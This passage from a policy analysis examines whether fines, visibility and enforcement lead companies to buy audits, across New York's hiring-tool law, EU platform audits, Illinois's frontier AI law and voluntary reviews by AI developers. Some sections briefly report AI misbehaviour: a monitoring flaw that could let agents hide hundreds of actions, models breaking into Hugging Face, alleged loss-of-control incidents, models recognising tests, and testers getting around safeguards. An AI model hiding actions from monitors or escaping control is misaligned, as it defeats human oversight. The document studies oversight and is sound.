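It is unclear how far the law itself was to blame. Wright and colleagues say it gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considers proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. The department cited a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, it received two complaints in two years and missed most of the test calls, so it would have seen little evidence either way.

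The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and to consult the technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The agency has since taken a tougher approach to enforcement, at least in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September 2026 the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public. The maximum daily fine has not changed, so if employers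 now publish more audits, the increase will be evidence about the effect of the chance of being caught.

### Platforms that could not hide

In the EU, the European Commission publishes a list of the companies that need an audit. It designates any platform or search engine that 10% of the EU's population visits each month, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. A company can challenge its designation in court, as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando did. Both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. These disputes over scope are public, whereas a New York employer can decide privately with its own lawyers whether it needs an audit.

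Companies on the list must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children, and hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check their compliance with the act as a whole. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, so the audit duty now applies to OpenAI. The audit will cover ChatGPT's duties under the act, which do not include a frontier safety framework.

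All 19 services due for an audit in the first round seem to have met their duty to publish it, since *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) counts 19 published sets of reports at the end of 2024. In the second round, all the designated services except the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published by early December 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Those two may have been late or had later deadlines.

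Most of the large platforms hired one of the Big Four accounting firms. Among the eight social media services in the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the four.

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services, all except Wikipedia, received an adverse or qualified overall opinion, meaning that the auditor found a failure serious enough to rule out a clean opinion. The platforms still published these reports, while some employers in New York apparently withheld theirs. One likely reason for the difference is that many people would notice if Facebook's report were missing.

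Most of the verdicts on individual duties were favourable. KPMG (2026) calculates that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments, so the figures apparently leave out every duty on which the auditor gave no opinion. KPMG audits one of the platforms and has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement.

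### Conclusions that the auditors withheld

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the central ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. It explained that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold significant evidence that contradicted EY's conclusions. KPMG likewise gave no opinion on six of TikTok's duties. Under the Commission's rules, an audit report should present a clear opinion on compliance, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* notes.

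Holznagel finds nothing in the act that allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully with the audit. An auditor has reason to be careful, because it would look foolish if it certified a platform shortly before the Commission found a breach, but a regulator's suspicion is also a good reason to look harder. FTI Consulting audited X's risk assessment while the Commission had a case open on the same subject, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of a robust and effective assessment.

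DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) covers the first-round audit opinions on every provider's risk duties. Four providers under investigation received no opinion. Most of the other findings were positive, and only X received a negative one.

The Big Four firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte also each stated that they gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. These include the recommender systems that choose which posts or products a user sees, which are among the most likely sources of the risks the act addresses. EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system to check that its main parameters matched the public description, rather than to assess harm.

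Another weakness of the audits is that the platform itself defined the law's ambiguous terms. EY agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's parent company, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, and stated in its assurance report that defining these terms was Meta's responsibility. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, and Facebook's definition of "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Facebook that a definition was too weak. The reports did at least make the definitions public, so regulators and campaigners can now dispute them.

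### Three fines, none for a missing audit

The Commission has fined three companies under the act, and none of the fines was for failing to hire an auditor:

- **X, €120 million, December 2025.** Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, lists the violations as misleading blue "verified" checkmarks, an inaccessible archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers' access to data.
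- **Temu, €200 million, May 2026.** The Commission found that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its marketplace, as Summers (2026), in *EU fines Temu $232M for sales of illegal products*, reports. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024.
- **AliExpress, €550 million, July 2026.** The company had failed both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal and counterfeit products, according to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*. The Commission reduced the fine partly because the act was new.

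By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, a German news report. Companies can avoid a fine by making binding promises to change, and Meta had just ended one case that way. The threat of a 6% fine is real, but no large platform is known to have refused an audit, so nobody has seen the fine imposed on one that did.

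The audits played little visible part in these cases. AliExpress's violations ran until June 2025, yet its first-round auditor must have either passed it on the two risk duties it had breached or given no opinion, since only X received negative opinions on those duties. The Commission ran its own tests of the platform and found illegal products still on sale weeks after someone had flagged them. In Temu's case, investigators posing as customers bought chargers and baby toys and had them tested for safety.

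Meta's case is similar. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk was largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly assessments. In the first round of audits, EY gave no opinion on how Facebook assessed its risks because the Commission was investigating. The Commission reached its preliminary finding more than two and a half years after opening the proceedings, and Meta can still contest it.

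X's auditor was the most critical on systemic risk, and X was the first company to be fined. The fine was for breaching other duties, and Holznagel points out that X may simply have complied less than its rivals. Even so, the sequence gives platforms no reason to prefer a demanding auditor.

### What the contrast can show

The table compares the two mandates with the Illinois audit duty.

| Feature | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
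|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Firms covered | Unknown number of employers | 19 services in the first round | A handful of developers |
| Who decides that a firm is covered | The employer | The Commission | The developer, from its computing power and revenue |
| Is a missing audit visible? | Seldom | Yes | Yes, for known large developers |
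| Who enforces | City consumer agency, mainly after complaints | Commission, with its own investigations | State Attorney General |

For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, about 2,200 times the $547,500 that Wright and colleagues calculate for New York. But the two laws differ in the number of firms, how clear their scope is, how visible a missing audit is and who the regulator is, as well as in the fine. With only two laws, we cannot tell which of these factors produced the difference in published audits.

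A higher fine would have done little to fix New York's main problem. An employer that can declare itself outside the law, with nobody able to contradict it, can ignore a $15,000 daily fine as easily as a $1,500 one. The European evidence doesn't show whether the maximum fine needed to be so large. A designated platform that published nothing would face questions from the Commission, journalists and researchers within weeks, so it might well have complied under the threat of a much smaller fine. Wikipedia, which a charity runs, published its audit like the others, although at the 6% maximum it would owe far less in euros than Meta. This only hints that a smaller fine would be enough, since the maximum is the same share of turnover for both.

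A better test would be for New York City to raise its daily fine without changing its enforcement or the definition of a covered tool. Researchers could then repeat the Cornell search and compare the results. They would still need to know how many employers were covered, so the city would have to settle the law's scope first and then wait before raising the fine.

### Where a frontier law would fall

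Like Europe's platforms, frontier developers are few and well known. Illinois requires developers to publish their audits, and it will publish a list of the companies that have filed a disclosure statement. If OpenAI or Google had no audit report on its website in 2029, people would notice. This visibility is probably the strongest reason to expect better compliance than in New York City, even though the fine for a first missing audit is less than twice the city's theoretical maximum for a year.

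The scope of the Illinois law is clearer than New York's but less certain than Europe's. A developer cannot escape it by saying that staff give the model's output little weight. However, the computing power used in training is not always public, and no authority designates the companies that exceed the threshold. A developer near the threshold could stay silent, and outsiders could not tell whether it owed an audit, which would be null compliance on a small scale. Illinois could largely prevent this by requiring developers to report this figure to the state and letting an official designate the companies that owe an audit.

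Enforcement in Illinois looks more like New York's. The Illinois Attorney General has no stated power to test a model, whereas the European Commission used its own tests to build the cases against Temu and AliExpress. The Attorney General would depend heavily on the auditor's report to learn of violations inside the company, but in Europe, auditors often withheld judgement on the most important duties.

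Illinois's audit standard could be weaker than Europe's. The Digital Services Act sets the duties, although EY let Facebook define some of the terms, while Illinois lets the developer write the framework that the auditor checks. New York avoids this problem by prescribing a formula, so two auditors with the same data should reach the same ratio. No comparable formula exists for measuring how well a company manages catastrophic risk.

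Audit results can be incriminating in Illinois, as in New York, and the problem is worse in Illinois because a developer's failure to follow its own framework is illegal, whereas a low impact ratio is not itself a violation of any law. A developer with a bad audit could hardly withhold the whole report unnoticed, so it would be more likely to press for mild wording, redact heavily, or welcome an auditor's decision to give no opinion.

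## Surveys and survey experiments

Inspection records and published audits show what companies did, but rarely why. Researchers have asked managers, members of the public and auditors about the reasons. None of these studies appears to have asked whether a higher fine would make a company buy an audit, and none sampled frontier developers. Their results are relevant to other factors a developer considers, such as its fear of liability, the cost of the audit and the goodwill it might earn.

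### Managers who read about regulation

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, ran an online experiment with 1,245 American managers at health care, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were starting to profit from it. A control group then read that companies would need to think about safety, privacy, bias and transparency, with no mention of regulation. The rest read about one of four kinds of regulation instead. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so differences between the groups' later answers are probably due to the texts.

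| What the managers read about | Number of business processes in which they planned to use AI | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed federal law requiring companies to disclose the effects of their AI systems | Down by 0.55, or about 16% | Up 3 percentage points |
| Their own industry's regulator | No clear change | Up 2.2 points |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | Down by slightly more than 0.55 | Up 2.7 points |
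| California's data privacy law | Down, after adjusting for differences between managers and firms | No change |

All four texts also made managers rate the safety of AI as more important. The extra money for strategy came mainly from the budgets for training staff and buying AI software from outside vendors. Managers did not clearly plan to spend more on AI overall.

None of the study's outcomes measured spending on audits. Managers divided their budgets among six categories (research, hiring, training, purchased software, computing and data, and strategy), and an auditor's fee does not obviously belong in any of them. Some managers might have counted it under strategy. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, describes that category as including ethical issues. But managers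 who wanted to hire more compliance staff or lawyers could also have chosen it.

The experiment also did not vary a fine. As Lee and colleagues describe the texts, the closest to a penalty was a reminder that a company could be liable under existing law. The reminder reduced planned use of AI at least as much as the proposed new law did, which suggests that many managers had not been thinking about their existing liability. It also had the most effect of any text on plans at companies with at least $10 million in revenue, where managers gave more of the budget to strategy and planned to hire more managers. A frontier developer needs 50 times that revenue to count as "large" in Illinois.

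The fall in planned AI use is the more convincing result, because for the proposed law and the liability reminder it barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between firms. The budget result is weaker because the paper compares four texts on 22 outcomes, so chance alone would produce about four results that pass the usual 5% significance test, and the increase in strategy spending passes it clearly only for the proposed federal law. The managers also took only about seven minutes on average to complete the survey, and their typical AI budget for the following year was only about $13,000, though Lee and colleagues suspected that some had answered in thousands of dollars.

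Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that it measured intentions, not behaviour. It recommends third-party examinations to reduce managers' uncertainty about the law, but did not test whether managers would pay for one.

### What the public rewards

A developer might buy an audit to win its customers' trust. In a 2026 survey experiment, researchers studied 3,002 people's views on AI audits using a conjoint design. Respondents in such a design typically choose between invented options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters to them. Respondents favoured companies that performed audits, but they valued internal audits less than external ones.

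This is some evidence that an outside auditor adds to a company's reputation. But a developer that audits itself would get part of the same goodwill without paying an outside firm or showing it any secrets. A developer therefore gains from a third-party audit for its reputation only if the extra goodwill outweighs the fees and the risk to proprietary information.

A survey respondent also gives up nothing by preferring an audited company, while a real customer might have to pay more or accept a less capable model. If customers reward any external audit, however shallow, a developer can earn their goodwill by hiring the cheapest auditor. Business customers may be harder to satisfy, since they can specify an audit's scope in a contract.

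People may find it easier to support oversight as voters than to pay for it as customers. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* reports on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults, who very strongly favoured monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. This support could lead legislators to mandate audits even if no customer switched to an audited product. It could also lead a developer to buy an audit voluntarily to try to avoid a mandate.

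### Why clients turn auditors down

Auditors have seen real companies decide whether to commission an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) combines a survey of 152 people in and around AI auditing with interviews of leading figures in the field. Only 56 of the respondents had worked on an audit, and many of the others were researchers or advocates. The two barriers the auditors ranked highest were that potential clients did not want an audit and that audits cost too much.

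Several interviewees blamed the reluctance on fear of legal liability. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, said companies' legal teams thought that not knowing how much their models discriminated gave the companies some protection. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, described lawyers who refused to allow even internal audits, so that the company could keep "plausible deniability". Coors had this problem with its brewery. If these lawyers are typical, a higher fine for the underlying violation would strengthen their objection to audits, unless the law protected audited companies.

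An internal audit lead at a social media company gave a different reason, saying that companies did not want to investigate their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. Penalty remission would do little for such a company, since it would still have to pay to fix the problem. A higher fine might persuade it to look, but only if it thought the regulator had a decent chance of finding the problem anyway.

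Much of this testimony concerns discrimination, where a rejected applicant or borrower can sue. The Illinois act gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach of a safety framework, so a frontier developer's lawyers may worry less about lawsuits in an ordinary year. They would worry far more after an accident, when an old audit report could help prove negligence.

The survey mainly shows confidentiality restricting auditors who already have a client. Of the auditors who worked under contract, 58% lacked access to data or technical details that they needed, while none of the in-house auditors did. Only 16 respondents worked under contract, so that percentage is based on a small sample. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for links to their audit process, seven linked to documentation and four to results. Several said that client confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing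 more. These answers do not show whether clients wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment, and technical ways of protecting secrets during an audit would help only with trade secrets.

Companies that agreed to an audit often did not act on its findings. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the client never made, and 65% said they needed, but did not have, a commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time. A fine that made companies buy audits would not necessarily make them act on the results.

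Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, though 53% would limit the requirement to high-stakes systems. Auditors would gain business from such a law, but they made up little more than a third of the sample, so self-interest cannot explain the whole result. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing company ORCAA, said that audits would not happen without pressure from regulators, lawsuits or threats to a company's reputation. She thought only the threat to reputation was working so far, and only sometimes. The respondents were comparing a mandate with no mandate, so their answers do not show how large the fine for non-compliance should be.

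### The British market for assurance

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed a broader industry, which it calls AI assurance, for its report *Assuring a responsible future for AI*. According to the health technology news outlet HTN, the department also drew on expert interviews, focus groups with the public and an economic analysis. *AI assurance*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the findings, reports that 524 companies in this market earn an estimated £1.01 billion a year. It also reports that demand and supply are both below their potential, and that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 if the right opportunities are taken.

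These figures are poor evidence of demand for audits. The £1.01 billion includes consulting, advice and training, which a company can buy without letting anyone examine its systems. Assurance firms also have a reason to say in a government survey that demand is held back, because the government may respond with subsidies, standards or a mandate. DSIT itself treats the growth of the industry as a policy goal.

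The reasons companies gave for not buying are more useful. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, consulted companies in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles, as its *From roadmap to reality* (2022) explains. Burges Salmon's *Barriers and enablers to effective AI assurance* lists the barriers the study identified, including missing skills, a lack of buy-in or resources, no standard approach and uncertainty about regulation.

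A company that has nothing against audits might still delay one if it is unsure whether a later law would accept it. Clearer rules could then increase demand even if the fines stayed the same. Most of the assurance providers who spoke to the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, stressed the importance of well-defined and widely accepted standards. Providers benefit from standards that make their services easier to sell, but the companies in CDEI's study, which were potential buyers, also mentioned the lack of standards.

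Buyers in defence and security have somewhat different reasons for seeking assurance. Imperial College London found that policy requirements and the need to check AI providers' claims increased their demand, while barriers to sharing information, confusion about the services on offer, a lack of funding and slow procurement reduced it. A defence ministry checking a supplier's AI may have to reveal its own secrets to the assessor, whereas a frontier developer would mostly reveal the design and security of its own models. Still, the finding shows that secrecy can hold back buyers who want the results of an assessment.

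### A Japanese argument about hiring software

In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) found no binding rules or penalties that made AI audits compulsory in Japan as of September 2023. They concluded that companies therefore had little incentive to buy audits, particularly since a thorough one was expensive. Their main example is software that makes hiring decisions from job applications and recorded interviews. They thought some employers might stop using it if they had to pay for a full external audit.

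The example is hypothetical. Ema and colleagues belonged to a study group that met about once a month and interviewed experts. They did not survey employers. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and on the fact that Japan had neither a mandate nor much demand. This evidence can't show that a mandate would have created the demand, or how large a fine it would have needed. Three of the six authors worked at Deloitte, whose business includes audits.

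They also mention reasons to buy an audit that the law doesn't require. An audit of the software's fairness might reassure an employer, and it could improve the provider's reputation. If that benefit exceeded the fee, a provider would want an audit even with no penalty.

Employers that abandon hiring software to avoid an audit would be acting much like the American managers who planned to use AI in fewer processes. One employer in New York had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. A frontier developer can't avoid an audit as easily, because AI is its main product. It could withhold a model from one state, but it would lose customers there. The evidence from companies that only use AI therefore probably overstates how often a developer would respond to an audit requirement by giving up the activity being audited.

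### Asking about fines directly

The 1995 Price Waterhouse survey of environmental auditing came closest to measuring how a larger fine would affect demand for audits, but its respondents were reacting to the idea of lower penalties. The British business survey in DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies* covered 1,347 leaders and managers, but it was about how they understood assurance terminology.

In a more useful experiment, researchers would tell some managers that a violation carries a $1 million fine and others that the fine is $600 million. They would also vary whether the law waives the fine after an audit, then ask the managers whether they would hire an outside auditor. If the economic models are right, the higher fine should make more managers say yes when the law waives all of it, and fewer when the law waives none of it and the audit would expose the violation. Researchers could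 try this with senior lawyers at large technology companies, who would understand the legal risks better than a general sample of managers.

Researchers could not run a survey experiment in the same way with frontier developers. Lee and colleagues had about 250 managers in each group. If ten developers were split evenly into two groups, one developer changing its answer would move its group's result by 20 percentage points. Researchers could survey many employees at each developer, but most employees have no say in whether the company hires an auditor.

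Developers would also have reasons to answer strategically. A company that admitted it would ignore a $1 million fine would give legislators a reason to raise it. A company that opposed a mandate might claim that it would buy audits anyway, to argue that no law was necessary. Anonymity would not help much, because with so few developers a reader could often guess which company gave each answer.

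## What frontier developers have done without a legal duty

Frontier developers had accepted a good deal of outside scrutiny by December 2026, especially that autumn. They were not responding to an existing fine for lacking an audit, because Illinois does not require one until January 2028. Most of the scrutiny was narrower than an audit, and the developers chose who carried it out, except in some early testing by governments.

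### Tests before release

Outside testing of frontier models began informally. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies worked with METR on pilot tests before release, and gave it some non-public access and computing credits. METR grew out of a group at the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. To judge the model's dangerous abilities reliably, the group would have had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. METR said outside evaluators needed "formal arrangements and access commitments".

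In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes examined its biological, cyber and software abilities. Sonnet completed 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had volunteered for the test, which brought it some unflattering publicity. But the institutes did not check whether Anthropic's staff were following the company's safety rules.

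In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own internal tests on models that the other had already released. This exercise provides little evidence about whether either company would have accepted an audit, because a competitor is hardly an independent body and testing a released model reveals few secrets.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted the job of embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing, supports it.

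### Reviews of risk reports and incidents

METR came closer to an audit when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For a 2025 pilot, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the section of the February 2026 report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

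METR published both reviews. It examined Anthropic's claims using non-public evidence, which is a large part of what an auditor does. However, METR mainly judged whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk was convincing, while an auditor would also check whether staff had followed the safety framework.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each send one researcher to examine the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company said it had fixed every flaw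 affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues described the investigation, which lasted six days and covered seven agreed questions. Such an investigation can explain one failure in detail, but it doesn't establish whether the company was keeping its other safety promises, and nobody can rely on investigations like this happening regularly.

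### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day, but the two companies then acted rather differently.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The non-profit SecureBio is reviewing a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological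 weapons and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture's work is at an early stage.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares its arrangement with the evaluators to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

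OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, divides the work among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

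Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to defeat the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo therefore has specific claims to check, as an auditor would, but they cover only one danger, and Apollo must work within agreed limits on access.

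NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met the pledge. He notes that the company linked the programme to its promises to the White House without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still expand the access, since it calls this a first phase. For now, the episode illustrates voluntary demand, under which a developer can reduce what it offered two months earlier without being fined.

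In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments and investigations of incidents. A developer that lets METR assess it may therefore pay little, though it still spends staff time and puts its secrets at risk. Its willingness to do so shows that it can tolerate that risk on terms it has negotiated, but not that it would pay several million dollars a year for an auditor.

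### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to:

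- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems;
- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and to fix any problems;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls operate as intended;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive the reports.

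A company can keep the third promise by hiring an evaluator and never commissioning an audit. The outside assessor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with modest aims for its controls could receive a good report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also contains no common test method and no government-appointed auditor. The quoted commitments do not require anyone to publish the results.

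The accord is not legally binding, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats an argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce it indirectly. The FTC acts against deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises an audit and does not get one may have deceived its customers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. After complaints about privacy in 2011, Google and Facebook each accepted orders that required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating its order. A company that breaks a voluntary promise to be audited could therefore be ordered to get an audit, and face a very large fine if it violates the order.

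The FTC would have an easier case against a company that hired no auditor than against one whose controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government might punish the company in other ways, such as export controls. If companies expect such punishment, the FTC's limited power to fine them matters less.

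The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. An auditor hired in December could therefore start work before the standards exist.

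By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had named outside evaluators. The other four signatories do not appear to have announced anything comparable. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts that, companies may be able to meet the December deadline with evaluations of particular risks.

### Developers' positions on mandates

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Illinois audit law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had also backed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Of the three, only SB 315 requires an audit, so Anthropic's support for it is better evidence that the company accepts an audit duty. The law costs both companies less than it would cost a rival with no experience of outside reviews, and its fines are small for developers of their size.

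Amodei went further in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, he called for compulsory third-party tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. That power is a much heavier threat than the Illinois fine. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a short block on its main product could cost more than many years of fines for missing audits.

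OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it appeared the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Two members of Congress were also circulating a draft bill. A company that expects some federal law has good reason to propose one it can accept, and supporting a moderate audit duty may help it avoid a stricter one.

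Opponents object to the cost and to the government's role. Technology companies fought earlier audit clauses in California as too burdensome. Cato argues that rules imposed in advance are often too prescriptive and can hold back innovation. It likes the accord partly because companies choose their own auditor without government licensing. That argument works better against licensing than against a mandate, since the Illinois law also lets developers choose an auditor without a licence.

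Cato warns that smaller companies will have no say in a standard that may eventually govern them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports similar discontent in August, when the White House met the leading developers to discuss rules for frontier models. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue, so rules written by the largest developers could also protect those developers from competition. The Illinois revenue threshold reduces this danger by exempting smaller developers from the audit.

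### Customers, insurers and courts

There is little public evidence that customers' demands led to any of these reviews, although business customers and government agencies can require audits in their contracts, and the accord's signatories mention building trust with customers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly attribute the reviews to the need for public accountability and, since September, to the accord.

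Insurance could create demand for audits, and its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for losses of $1 billion and estimates a 2% chance of paying out in a given year. If a good audit persuaded it that the chance was 1%, its expected payout would fall by $10 million, and it could cut the premium by about as much. That would exceed the $7.6 million in costs in the earlier example. With cover of only $100 million, the saving would be $1 million and the developer would decline the audit. So insurers are unlikely to create demand for thorough audits while they refuse to cover the largest AI risks.

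Liability gives developers a more immediate reason to seek outside review. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. An outside review could help OpenAI argue that it now takes more care, though the findings might also help the state's case. California's SB 813 adds little to this incentive.

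Federal prosecutors may also reward independent testing with leniency. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on judging companies' AI compliance programmes, which emphasises independent testing among other things. Prosecutors already consider such programmes when deciding how to resolve a case. This leniency resembles penalty remission, except that a company can't know in advance how much it will get. The guidance came too late to explain the evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic had already arranged, but it could encourage more.

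### Incidents or expected regulation?

The main events of 2026 fall close together:

| Date | Voluntary step | Law, politics or incident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | OpenAI publishes its federal blueprint | White House order on advanced AI the day before |
| 6 July | | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| July | METR and Redwood begin their pilot at OpenAI on the 21st | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
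| 9 September | | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators | |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord | |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four assessors | California sues OpenAI the same week |
| 3 December | Signatories agree to hire auditors by 31 December | Justice Department guidance |

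The promises of embedded evaluators came about two months after the Hugging Face breach and three days after California's new laws, so their timing fits both the view that incidents drive demand for audits and the view that expected regulation does. Both pressures were present for the whole autumn, and the breach itself made regulation more likely. A company might have behaved the same way whether it feared only new laws or only another breach.

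Announcement dates are also a poor guide to when companies made their decisions. OpenAI must have been negotiating with its four assessors before California sued, so the lawsuit is very unlikely to have started those talks, although OpenAI may have expected it. The July pilot presumably also took time to arrange, and might have gone ahead without the breach. METR's first pilots and its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report came before both the breach and the Illinois law, so there was already some demand.

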